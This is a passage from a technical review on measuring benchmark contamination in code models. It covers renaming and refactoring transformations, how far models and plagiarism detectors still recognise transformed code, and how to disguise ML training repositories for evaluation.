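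The control is too small for that conclusion. A score of 17.27% on 110 tasks is 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the transformation removed 11.2 of 46.8 points, or 24% of the model's successes. The same relative loss here would be four or five tasks, about 4.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference of:

± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.173 × 0.827 / 110) ≈ ± 10 points

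That interval easily includes a 4.1-point drop. It narrowly excludes an 11.2-point drop, but a model that solves only 19 tasks would have to lose 12 of them to drop that far. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it needs the results for each task, and 110 tasks would probably still be too few. If 10% of the tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, Miller's formula gives a requirement of about 450 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.1-point drop.

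The amount of work the agent did is more informative, because every task contributes to it, solved or not. With the transformation, GPT-5.4-mini's actions rose by 8% on the newer tasks and 76% on Verified, and its input tokens rose by 22% and 255% respectively. If the new names made searching harder by the same amount everywhere, the increases should have been closer. Without the transformation, the model also took more actions on the newer tasks (15.8, compared with 11.3 on Verified), as one would expect if it knew less about them.

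Even so, the two sets of tasks differ in more than age. The researchers report that the extra work was greater in widely used, long-established projects. This suggests that the agent could no longer use some of its general knowledge of those projects, which it could have had without seeing the fix for the bug. The control also used only one model, and the others may respond differently to new names.

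SchrodingerRepo replaces names with plausible English words, which can mislead the agent as well as hide the originals. For example, a ledger is a record of accounts, but a `QuerySet` represents a database query. A storage engine is the part of a database that reads and writes stored data, but Django's `db` folder contains the code that lets an application use a database. Shen and colleagues found that substituting similar words lowered code-writing scores more than meaningless placeholders did, so some of the drop on Verified could come from false hints. Repeating Level 2 with neutral names such as `Class17` would help measure this effect.

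Results on another benchmark also suggest that the transformation itself makes tasks harder. SWE-QA asks questions about a repository, so there is no bug fix to recall. On 144 questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mainly because of the new names. DeepSeek's fell by only 0.6. GPT-5.4-mini may have learned about these projects in training too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the transformation leaves difficulty unchanged.

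### Changes that are meant to add work

RepoMirage makes finding the relevant code harder on purpose. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can combine information from many files, and did not set out to measure memory. They made three changes to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

- They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files, so that an import no longer shows where the code comes from.
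- They renamed the file that needs fixing and put a folder with its old name in its place, which passes on the contents of the renamed file. Nearby they added decoys, similar files with altered details.
- They moved constants out of the code and into separate data files.

The repositories passed the same checks as before. Eight models, also running in mini-swe-agent, solved an average of 66.8% of the original tasks and 49.8% of the transformed ones. The drops ranged from 12.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26.6 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each of the three changes lowered scores on its own, and combining them lowered scores further.

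These drops are larger than most from SchrodingerRepo, but they are not stronger evidence of memorization, because a programmer who had never heard of the project would also have to follow the import chain and rule out the decoys. In a related task, the agent had to restore a missing link in such a chain. Adding a summary of how the repository had changed to the prompt raised GPT-5's success rate from 11.1% to 81.9%, so most of its failures without the summary came from not understanding the artificial layout.

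RepoMirage could still put a model that remembers where the fault was at a particular disadvantage, because the remembered path now leads to a folder that only refers to the real file. Without unseen tasks for comparison, the results can't show how large this effect is.

Researchers have also changed the task instead of the repository. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) alters the issue text for a different purpose, to make the evaluation more realistic. A real request may contain less information than a carefully written issue, so a lower score could reflect the missing information. In contrast, Level 1 of SchrodingerRepo is meant to keep all the information and change only the wording.

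### Knowing the fix and knowing the project

On a SWE-bench task, an agent can benefit from its training by remembering the fix or by knowing the project well enough to find the relevant files quickly. Django's folders have had much the same names for years, and many tutorials mention them, so an agent may go straight to `django/db/models/` without ever having seen the bug.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model has memorized a patch or knows the library in general. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A Django programmer could know that from the release notes without having read the patch. But the repository in the task predates the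 change, so this general knowledge revealed part of the answer.

Renaming removes both advantages at once, and the comparison with SWE-rebench doesn't separate them, because the projects may be less familiar as well as the tasks being newer. Three groups of tasks would do so. The drops in this table are constructed:

| Tasks | Drop after renaming |
|---|---|
| Old tasks in famous projects | 11 points |
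| New tasks in famous projects | 7 points |
| New tasks in little-known projects | 3 points |

If the groups are otherwise comparable, remembering particular tasks accounts for 4 points and familiarity with the projects for another 4. The new names themselves account for the remaining 3.

Recent benchmarks could supply the middle group. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 284 new tasks for 18 open-source repositories. They compared the agents' work on the test-writing and refactoring tasks with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of leaked answers. Vrdoljak and colleagues collected 100 tasks whose solutions have never been published, 98 of which are new changes to public projects. They blocked the agent's access to later versions of the code and kept 76 tasks private. In both benchmarks, the solutions should be new to the models, but the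 projects may be very familiar.

Whether an agent's familiarity with a repository is a problem depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Remembering the fix makes the score misleading for almost any purpose, because new bugs have no published fixes. Knowing Django, however, is an advantage if the agent will be working on Django. If a company wants to predict how the agent will do on its private code, the same knowledge inflates the score, because the agent won't know that company's folders and classes.

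But a renamed Django is an imperfect substitute for private code. A company's programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, and the agent can learn from those names. If SchrodingerRepo's names mislead the agent, its scores may underestimate how well the agent would do in an unfamiliar but sensibly named repository. New tasks in a private repository would measure that without any renaming.

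## What can still be recognised after a transformation

A contaminated model can pass a transformation test if it still recognises the code, which depends on what the transformation leaves unchanged. The unchanged parts may allow a model to predict the original names or recall how the solution works, and may allow a plagiarism detector to match the sequence of operations.

### Restoring names

Software companies often replace the names in a program with meaningless ones before distributing it, to make it harder for competitors to read. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested whether language models can reverse this. They ran 51 Java projects through three standard tools, which changed the names of classes, methods and fields, usually to one or two letters. They then gave three models one method at a time, with the replaced names marked, and asked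 for new ones.

One method, renamed `g`, checked whether a file could be read. Qwen3-30B restored its original name, `isReadable`, and two of the other four names. For the remaining two, it proposed `getResource` instead of `getURL` and `logger` instead of `log`, which are both reasonable names.

The table shows how often the models restored a name exactly.

| What the model saw | Qwen3-30B | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
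|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.7% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| Also an outline of its class | 7.5% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| Also the rest of the class | 8.4% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| Also methods that call it or that it calls | 8.4% | 6.5% | 16.4% |

DeepSeek benefited most from more context. Field names were the easiest to restore. When a search tool supplied related code from the repository, DeepSeek restored 32.9% of field names, 13.3% of class names and 10.4% of method names. In a separate task, where the models had to spot which names had changed, class names were the hardest. Queyrut and colleagues suggest class names are difficult because they often refer to ideas defined elsewhere in the program.

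Scores for approximate matches are much higher but easy to misread, because even poor guesses score well above zero. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, DeepSeek reached 60.4 out of 100, while the older tool Anti-ProGuard reached 44.6 without restoring any name exactly.

Changing the control flow as well made the names slightly harder to guess. On 100 methods, it lowered BERTScore from 47.3 to 44.7 for Qwen and from 45.2 to 43.4 for OLMo. Encrypting the text strings made almost no difference.

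These results mostly measure guessing, because the projects date from August 2025 or later, after Qwen's release and the end of OLMo's training data. Queyrut and colleagues also removed methods they found in OLMo's training data. DeepSeek's model came out in July 2026, so some of its lead could come from having been trained on the projects.

Suggesting a plausible name, restoring the original name and identifying the project are three different tasks. In the earlier example, `shipping_cost`, renaming turned `weight` into `v3`. A model might suggest `total_grams`, which describes the variable well but isn't the original name. It might also suggest `weight` without having seen the code, because the loop adds up values labelled `"grams"`. Neither name would identify the shop's repository that the function came from. Only a distinctive name would do that, such as `QuerySet`, which practically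 identifies Django.

Anti-ProGuard first looks for known applications with similar instructions, then copies their names, so a match would also reveal the code's origin. It probably restored nothing here because its database of 1,684 Android apps didn't include these projects.

Models can also undo changes to a program's structure. In *JSDEOBSBENCH*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) applied seven transformations, alone and in combination, to 1,298 JavaScript solutions to competition problems. These included renaming, adding dead code, hiding strings and heavily restructuring control flow. They then tested how well six models could restore readable code. GPT-4o did best, and 93.4% of its programs passed the original tests. Its code had an average similarity to the originals of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for Synchrony, a rule-based tool.

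The similarity score compares syntax trees and data flow, so it doesn't measure how many original names the models recovered. The solutions also come from a public dataset, and without unseen programs for comparison, we can't tell how much the models relied on memory to restore the code. Still, anyone looking for the source of transformed code could have a model clean it up and then compare the result with known repositories, so a transformation may hide less than a direct comparison suggests.

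### Memory that survives a change of wording

A model doesn't need the old names if it has learned what the code does. In the functional memorization tests described in the first section, Meeus and colleagues gave the models only each function's signature and the code before it, without the function's description. For the open model OLMo 3, the reference model was a version saved before the training stage that included the functions under study.

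One training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with the same values but a different structure, and its output matched the training function's on 80% of the test inputs. The reference model's function matched on none of them. This is strong evidence of memorization because nobody could work out those values from the signature. Yet the text overlap between OLMo's function and the training function was 0.26, far below the 0.75 that Meeus and colleagues use as the threshold for near-verbatim copying.

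Of the functions that the execution tests flagged, 92.2% fell below that threshold, so a search for copied text would have missed them. The rates were 1.0 to 3.4% for OLMo 3 32B and 0.7 to 2.8% for the 7B version, depending on the programming language and dataset. Some of the difference from the reference model may come from general improvement, since the later training also included other code.

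Functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced in different wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data that were similar in meaning but not in text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This doesn't prove that the duplicates caused the model to reproduce the functions, because common functions are also easier to write. But if many programmers have posted their own versions of a benchmark solution, a model may well learn the logic without depending on any one set of names, and renaming the identifiers in the benchmark would then do little to prevent recall.

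Execution tests take two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute. The best was a language model that judged whether two functions behave alike. It found 68% of the matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. Measures of text overlap found 26 to 29% at the same false-positive rate. But only about 2% of the functions were true matches. Among 10,000 functions, the language model would find about 134 of 197 matches and wrongly flag 98 others, so about 42% of the functions it flagged would not be matches.

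### Lowering the signs of contamination

Before this work on functional memory, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried in *CODECLEANER* to remove signs of contamination by rewriting the code. Their toolkit has 11 transformations for Python, including renaming, converting loops, flipping conditions and reformatting. They applied nine of them to 384 methods from The Stack and measured how much of each method's text still appeared in The Stack in long exact runs.

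Applying all the transformations together lowered the average overlap from 87% to 22%. But exact overlap is easy to disrupt, because one changed character breaks every run that contains it. Reformatting alone, such as changing quotation marks and spaces, lowered the median from 92% to about 63%, though most people would probably still recognise a program with new quotation marks. In Java, where the overlap began at 98%, renaming lowered it only to 81%.

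Cao and colleagues also scored how familiar the code was to four models, using the 20% of tokens to which each model assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the average change in this score for individual transformations. A positive value means the code became less familiar.

| Transformation | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Adding decorators, such as one that times the function | +0.50 |
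| Replacing names with synonyms | +0.35 |
| Converting loops | +0.07 |
| Flipping conditions | +0.06 |
| Reordering the parts of a logical condition | −0.02 |
| Reformatting | −0.05 |

Decorators have the largest effect, but they don't change the original function's body. They add a line the model doesn't expect, and a score based on the least likely tokens will reflect that line even if the rest is as familiar as before. Synonyms can affect the score in the same way. Cao and colleagues had no unseen code for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the score would have risen on code the model hadn't memorized. In *ALIAS*, which did have such a comparison, about half of the likelihood gain from training remained after renaming.

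### Membership tests on transformed code

Some membership tests rely on the names themselves. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) treats a model's ability to fill in missing names as evidence that it trained on a file. The paper's tool, TraWiC, hides one element of the file at a time and prompts the model to restore it. The hidden elements are variable names, function names, class names, strings, comments and docstrings. A restored name has to match the original exactly, while a string or comment only has to be similar. A classifier then combines the results.

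TraWiC was 83.87% accurate on over 10,700 files from 314 projects. NiCad and JPlag, two tools for finding copied code, were 47.64% and 55% accurate when used for the same purpose. To justify exact matching, Majdinasab and colleagues cite a finding that two developers choose the same name for the same variable only 6.9% of the time. Qwen and OLMo restored between 5% and 8% of names in projects they had probably never seen. The two rates cover different kinds of names, but their similarity suggests that a single match is weak evidence and that a test needs many matches.

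Renaming the identifiers in a file before running TraWiC would remove most of the evidence from names. A model trained on code containing `weight` would not be expected to predict `xq7vd` in its place. But ordinary renaming leaves strings, and often comments, unchanged, and Majdinasab and colleagues report that these can help reveal training data even after obfuscation. The membership test based on adversarial prompts, described earlier, depends on the model still recognising code after small edits.

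A poor choice of comparison code can make it impossible to tell whether a membership test still works after renaming. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) takes Python code that it treats as training data, transforms it automatically, and labels the results as code the model has not seen. A test that correctly recognised the original behind a renamed copy would therefore be marked wrong. About 40% of the transformations are an aggressive kind that adds redundant code and deliberately breaks the logic, and 5% produce entirely different material, such as database queries. A classifier could separate these from ordinary Python by style alone, so a test could score well without detecting any memorised code. Code that does not appear in the training data in any form would make a fairer comparison.

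### How similarity tools work

Universities use similarity tools to find students who have copied each other's programs, and some machine learning benchmarks use them to compare agents' solutions with published Kaggle notebooks. They need a copy of the suspected original, but they don't need a language model. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, describe one such tool. It works roughly as follows:

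1. It parses each file into a syntax tree, which removes spacing and comments.
2. It replaces each name with a marker for its kind and writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens.
3. It takes every run of k consecutive tokens and turns it into a number called a hash. Identical runs get identical hashes.
4. It keeps a selection of the hashes as the file's fingerprint. A method called winnowing picks the smallest hash in each group of neighbours, so two files with a long enough run in common will always share a fingerprint.
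5. It reports the share of fingerprints that two files have in common.

Take three lines that work out the cost of a parcel:

```python
weight = 500
rate = RATES[country]
cost = rate * weight
```

Write `N` for any name and `#` for any number. A simplified version of the token sequence is:

```
N = # N = N [ N ] N = N * N
```

Renaming `weight`, `rate`, `country` and `cost` to `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` gives exactly the same sequence, so every fingerprint stays the same. Swapping the first two lines does change it:

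```
N = N [ N ] N = # N = N * N
```

Ten of the 11 runs of four tokens also occur in the original, but only one of the seven runs of eight tokens does, because most of the longer runs cross a boundary between lines that are not adjacent in the original.

Shorter runs would therefore make the tool more resistant to reordering but would also produce more false matches. Since the tool ignores names, three lines that calculate a sports score could have the same sequence as the parcel example. Moving a large block, such as a whole function, disrupts matching less than shuffling single lines, because most runs inside the block stay intact.

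JPlag also compares token sequences, but it doesn't use fingerprints. It finds the longest stretches that two programs share, marks them as matched, and repeats the search on the remaining tokens. Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop affects both tools because it replaces some kinds of token and adds others.

### What defeats similarity tools

Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, compared Dolos, JPlag and five similarity measures on Java programs with six levels of disguise. They tested how well each method ranked plagiarised pairs above independently written ones. All the methods did best at the first level, where only comments and layout had changed. Renaming and reordered declarations, the second and third levels, had less effect than the later changes. Performance fell from the fourth level onwards, which covers splitting and merging functions,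 changing loops and rewriting conditions.

Dolos had the best overall ranking on unprocessed code. After Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, extra spacing and import statements, CrystalBLEU ranked above it. CrystalBLEU compares short runs of tokens but ignores the most common ones, which appear in nearly every program. The result for renaming is based on only 65 plagiarised pairs, 57 of them from a single dataset of introductory exercises.

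Automatic refactoring can make plagiarised programs look almost unrelated. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) made various behaviour-preserving changes at random places in Java programs, then measured the programs' similarity with the plagiarism detector JPlag. In the four datasets, the median similarity of plagiarised pairs differed from that of independent pairs by only 7.8 to 18.8 percentage points. The gap was widest for the dataset of large programs, probably because the changes are harder to apply throughout a large program. A whole repository might therefore be harder to disguise than a single exercise.

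Developers have responded with countermeasures. *Same Same But Different* (2025) notes that recent tools can handle reordered statements and inserted dead code, but that existing defences do not cope with refactoring. It presents a new framework, Nocte, to address refactoring. The next version of JPlag may therefore detect the origin of transformed code that the current version misses.

The table shows how each transformation affects each way of recognising code. A dash means that none of the studies above measured that combination.

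| Transformation | Guessing the original names | A model's familiarity with the code | Exact text overlap with training data | Dolos and JPlag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | — | Slightly higher | Median falls from 92% to about 63% | Almost no effect, by design |
| Renaming | Models restore about 5–16% exactly | Lower, but about half of the gain from training remains | Falls from 98% to 81% in Java | Little effect, by design |
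| Reordering | — | Slightly lower when methods change places | Median falls from 78% to 50% when methods change places, probably in part from reformatting | Breaks some matches, though countermeasures exist |
| Changing control flow | Slightly harder | Slightly lower | Falls little beyond the effect of reformatting | Plagiarised pairs become harder to rank |
| Mixed automatic refactoring | — | — | — | JPlag separates copies from independent programs by only 8–19 points |

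## Disguising machine learning training code and starter repositories

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can improve a well-known public training script. The papers, forum posts and later versions that show how others improved it are also public. If the agent recognises the script, it may apply an improvement it remembers instead of finding one. The evaluator could try to prevent this with a disguise, a transformation that keeps the problem the same but hides where it came from.

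A disguise has to remove more cues than the transformations in a memorization test, because a single remaining cue can make the disguise fail, and training code has many cues besides names. A memorization test can work even if some cues remain, since the evaluator measures the difference between two scores.

### What a starter repository gives away

A starter repository is the code an agent receives at the beginning of a machine learning task. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, built eight research tasks on well-known public repositories. For each task, the agent receives:

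- a description of the task, with its objectives and expected outputs;
- the complete code of the repository;
- suggestions for which files to change;
- the parts of the code it must not change, so that the evaluation stays fair;
- the commands that run the training and the evaluation;
- the score of the existing method, called the baseline;
- the metrics it should improve.

In one task, the code trains MoCo, a method of learning from unlabelled images, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The baseline's accuracy is 0.7562. Together, the method, data and score would identify the line of research even if every variable had a new name.

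Each of the 48 tasks in *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives the agent the research paper as a PDF, along with the repository, the dataset and the published score. Disguising the code would achieve little if the agent could still read the paper.

An evaluator can sometimes withhold the paper and give agents only the code. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the repositories of four published papers and deleted all numerical results from the papers so that agents couldn't copy them. The agents had to rewrite the functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the original code's. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of 85 tasks when it had the paper and 34.1% when it had only the code, a difference of one task.

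Kim and colleagues explain that the agent could often infer the missing function from the rest of the code. GPT-4o may also have memorized some of these public repositories, but the experiment did not test for that. When four functions were missing, the agent solved no tasks without the paper. For larger tasks, the evaluator would therefore have to rewrite the paper's instructions instead of withholding them.

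The next table lists the main clues in training code. Hyperparameters are settings the author chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

| Clue | Example | Do renaming and restyling remove it? | What else would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of projects, files and classes | `GPT`, `MoCo` | Yes | |
| Comments | `# token embeddings` | Yes, but useful information may go too | |
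| Paths | `openwebtext/train.bin` | Yes, if the files on disk also get new names | |
| Library calls | `nn.Embedding` | No | Hiding each call inside a new function |
| Layer order and tensor shapes | 12 blocks, each 768 numbers wide | No | A different model |
| Vocabulary size | 50,304 tokens | No | A different way of splitting or padding the vocabulary |
| Hyperparameters | A learning rate of 0.0006 | No | Different training |
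| Data loader and data | Small photographs in ten classes | No | A different format or different data |
| Target score | A mean error of 0.427 | No | A new baseline |

One forecasting task in DeltaML-Bench has a baseline error of 0.427, and another task, which predicts a molecular property, has a baseline error of 0.065. Such a number, combined with the name of the metric and a look at the data, may be enough to identify the paper. Leaving the score out of the instructions helps only a little, because an agent will often run the baseline first and see roughly the same number.

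A renaming tool may overlook the version history, licence, installation instructions and old training logs, all of which can contain the project's name. The evaluator should delete or rewrite them, and block the agent's access to the internet.

### A small GPT script before and after

nanoGPT is Andrej Karpathy's small public repository for training GPT models. The following shortened script is in its style:

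```python
# Train a GPT on OpenWebText
import numpy as np
import torch
import torch.nn as nn
from model import Block

vocab_size, block_size = 50304, 1024
n_layer, n_head, n_embd = 12, 12, 768

class GPT(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.wte = nn.Embedding(vocab_size, n_embd)  # token embeddings
        self.wpe = nn.Embedding(block_size, n_embd)  # position embeddings
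        self.h = nn.ModuleList([Block(n_embd, n_head) for _ in range(n_layer)])
        self.ln_f = nn.LayerNorm(n_embd)
        self.lm_head = nn.Linear(n_embd, vocab_size, bias=False)

    def forward(self, idx):
        pos = torch.arange(idx.size(1), device=idx.device)
        x = self.wte(idx) + self.wpe(pos)
        for block in self.h:
            x = block(x)
        return self.lm_head(self.ln_f(x))

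torch.manual_seed(1337)
data = np.memmap("openwebtext/train.bin", dtype=np.uint16, mode="r")
model = GPT()
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), lr=6e-4,
                              betas=(0.9, 0.95), weight_decay=0.1)
```

The model turns each token and its position into separate lists of 768 numbers, called embeddings. It adds the two embeddings, passes the result through 12 identical blocks and then scores every possible next token. The last lines set the random seed, open the training data and create the optimizer, which updates the model's weights during training.

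Here is the same script after consistent renaming, some reordering and restyling:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch import nn
from m2 import C2

K1 = 1024
K2 = 50304
K3 = 768
K4 = 12
K5 = 12

class C1(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.a1 = nn.LayerNorm(K3)
        self.a2 = nn.Embedding(K2, K3)
        self.a3 = nn.Embedding(K1, K3)
        self.a4 = nn.ModuleList([C2(K3, K4) for _ in range(K5)])
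        self.a5 = nn.Linear(K3, K2, bias=False)

    def forward(self, v1):
        v2 = torch.arange(v1.size(1), device=v1.device)
        v3 = self.a3(v2) + self.a2(v1)
        for v4 in self.a4:
            v3 = v4(v3)
        v3 = self.a1(v3)
        return self.a5(v3)

v5 = np.memmap("d1/f1.bin", dtype=np.uint16, mode="r")
torch.manual_seed(1337)
v6 = C1()
v7 = torch.optim.AdamW(
    v6.parameters(), weight_decay=0.1, betas=(0.9, 0.95), lr=6e-4
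)
```

The words "GPT" and "OpenWebText" are gone, but many clues remain:

- Two embeddings, a stack of identical blocks, a `LayerNorm` and a linear layer without a bias are the usual parts of a GPT.
- The smallest GPT-2 model also has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and room for 1,024 tokens.
- GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. nanoGPT rounds this up to 50,304, a multiple of 64, to make training faster.
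- The seed and the optimizer's settings are nanoGPT's defaults.
- The data file contains token numbers. Anyone with GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can turn them back into web pages.

The padded vocabulary, the seed and the optimizer's settings together point to nanoGPT or one of the many repositories derived from it. The architecture alone does not identify the repository, because many projects train a model of GPT-2's size.

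An evaluator can remove a few of these clues without changing the problem much. Changing the seed slightly changes the results of individual runs. Storing the token numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the size of the file but keeps the numbers the same. The evaluator can also move library calls into helper functions with new names, but the agent can open the helper file and read them, so this mostly lengthens the search, as happened with the renamed repositories in SWE-bench.

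Removing the remaining clues changes the task. Suppose the evaluator reduces the width from 768 to 640 to hide the resemblance to GPT-2. A standard GPT block has about 12 × width² weights, so the 12 blocks shrink from about 85 million weights to 59 million:

12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 84.9 million

12 × 12 × 640² ≈ 59.0 million

A model with 31% fewer weights in its blocks will usually have a higher loss (a measure of its prediction error) after training on the same data. It also trains faster, may need a different learning rate, and can't load GPT-2's published weights. The published target no longer applies, so the evaluator has to measure a new baseline.

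The result may still be a good task, but it is a new one, like the altered problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote for MBPP+, so the agent's score is no longer comparable with published results. The change may not prevent recall either. If the public solution was a better learning-rate schedule or a different optimizer, the same idea would probably help at a width of 640 too.

### Faults peculiar to training code

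A fault in training code can easily go unnoticed because the faulty version may still run and learn. Many of these faults come from names. PyTorch, the library in the example, saves weights under the names of the attributes that hold them. A checkpoint (a file of saved weights) from the original script would store the token embeddings as `wte.weight`, but in the disguised model they are named `a2.weight`. By default, loading the checkpoint into the disguised model stops with an error. With `strict=False`, PyTorch skips names that don't match, and the model silently keeps its random starting values for those weights. The tool therefore has to translate the names in every checkpoint.

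Code can also select weights by name. nanoGPT gives smaller starting values to all weights whose names end in `c_proj.weight`. If a tool renames `c_proj` but leaves that string unchanged, no names match, and these weights start out too large. The script still runs without an error but trains a slightly different model.

Reordering statements can change a model's starting weights. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the program uses the next numbers in that sequence each time it creates a layer. If it creates two layers in the opposite order, both get different starting weights than before. The dependency graph used for reordering therefore needs an arrow between any two statements that draw from the same random generator. Without these arrows, the five layers in the example could appear in any of 120 orders. With them, only five orders remain, because only `LayerNorm`, which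 starts with fixed values, can move.

Even that move is safe only when training starts from the beginning. AdamW keeps running averages for each weight, and PyTorch saves them by position instead of by name. If someone resumed an old run with the disguised script, the averages would be applied to the wrong weights. Renaming data files can also change the order in which the model sees the data if the loader reads files alphabetically.

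Reordering or regrouping a sum of three or more numbers can change its last digit, because computers round decimal numbers to a limited precision. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can grow until the two runs have visibly different losses, although neither version is wrong. Swapping the two embeddings in the example is harmless, because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum.

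The benchmark's checks may also depend on names. The scoring script in DeltaML-Bench calls a function named `evaluate`, so a renaming tool must either keep that name or change the script too. Moukpe and colleagues also check the agent's code for signs of cheating, including words such as "dummy" and "fake", and score violations as zero. A tool that renamed a variable to `dummy1` could cause a legitimate solution to score zero.

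### Checking that training stays the same

The project's unit tests are not enough here, because they rarely cover a whole training run. It is better to compare the loss curves, which record the loss at each step:

1. Load the same saved weights into both versions and compare their outputs on one fixed batch of data. This finds mistakes in the model and in the translation of the checkpoint.
2. Run the original script twice with the same seed, machine and library versions. Some graphics-card operations add numbers in an order that varies, so even these two runs may differ.
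3. If the two curves are identical, run the transformed script with the same seed. Its curve should also be identical.
4. If it isn't, repeat a few steps of both versions in 64-bit precision. Differences caused by rounding should become far smaller, while a missing initialisation rule or a changed random sequence will have the same effect as before.
5. If exact agreement is impossible, train both versions with many seeds and compare the distributions of their final losses.

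The last comparison needs an equivalence test. Suppose the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the evaluator will accept a difference of up to 0.005. If the two versions are truly equivalent, the test needs about 18 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing it. That is practical for a script that trains in minutes. If the script takes a day, the evaluator may have to keep the original order of all random draws and sums, so that a single pair of runs is enough.

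The 5% tolerance that Kim and colleagues used to grade agents would be too wide for this purpose. If the original loss is 3.00, the tolerance allows any loss from 2.85 to 3.15, which could hide several of the faults described above.

### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Preliminary searches found no study that transforms machine learning starter repositories and measures whether models still recognise them. The nearest evidence comes from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into tasks for agents. The agent gets a description and a dataset, writes its own code, and earns a medal if its predictions would have ranked high enough in the original competition.

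To test for memorization, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand. They removed each competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't strictly need. GPT-4o, running in an agent program called AIDE, attempted each rewritten task ten times. It won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for the original descriptions.

The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about −2.2 to 2.4 points. A drop of 2.4 points would mean losing more than a quarter of the model's medals, so the result doesn't exclude a substantial effect of memorization.

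The rewriting may also have left the competitions recognisable. Chan and colleagues published one rewritten description, for `champs-scalar-coupling`, a competition in which agents predict the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. It omits the organisers, prizes and dates, but keeps the required column name `scalar_coupling_constant`, file names such as `mulliken_charges.csv` and `dipole_moments.csv`, the unusual scoring formula and the sample row numbers. Chan and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o whether it recognised the competition. The unchanged score could mean that GPT-4o wasn't using remembered solutions, or that it recognised the competitions under both descriptions.

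Chan and colleagues also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They took the average probability the model gave to each token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, in which winners typically explain their methods. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score. This is only weak evidence that memory didn't help the agent, because more familiar competitions may also have been harder. The comparison also can't detect an advantage that GPT-4o had equally in all the competitions.

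The agents that Chan and colleagues tested won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of the later competitions, which they note were often harder. They conclude that contamination had minimal effects on their results, but make no guarantees about future models.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that an agent called Malena, using the model GLM 5.2, won medals in 62.5% of its attempts on 30 MLE-bench competitions. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the later study used fewer competitions, repaired some of them and ran on a more powerful graphics card. But the score of an agent that wins this often could fall much further when the competitions are disguised, so repeating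 the test of rewritten descriptions with a current model would be more informative.

### Comparing agents' code with public solutions

Brilliantov and colleagues checked whether Malena's code resembled 1,350 public solutions to the competitions, which they had not disguised. They used the plagiarism detector Dolos, which ignores names, but replaced its usual score with containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the larger one. Malena's files were much shorter than most public notebooks, so a copied fragment would have had little effect on the usual score.

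For comparison, they measured how much the public solutions resembled one another. They flagged a pair of agent and public code if both its containment and its longest matching run of tokens exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of public solutions. They flagged none of the 924,750 pairs.

They also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a piece of code means. The table gives both measures, and a higher value on either means greater similarity.

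| Measure | Pairs | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two public solutions | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Containment | Agent and public solution | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Embedding similarity | Two public solutions | 0.735 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Embedding similarity | Agent and public solution | 0.773 | 0.896 | 0.919 |

The containment percentiles are less informative than they look, because about 93% of the pairs come from different competitions and were unlikely to match anyway. The absence of flagged pairs is stronger evidence, because the flagging rule applied to each pair separately. The embedding comparison used only pairs from the same competition. At the median, the agent's code was slightly closer to public solutions than those solutions were to each other, but it had fewer very close matches.

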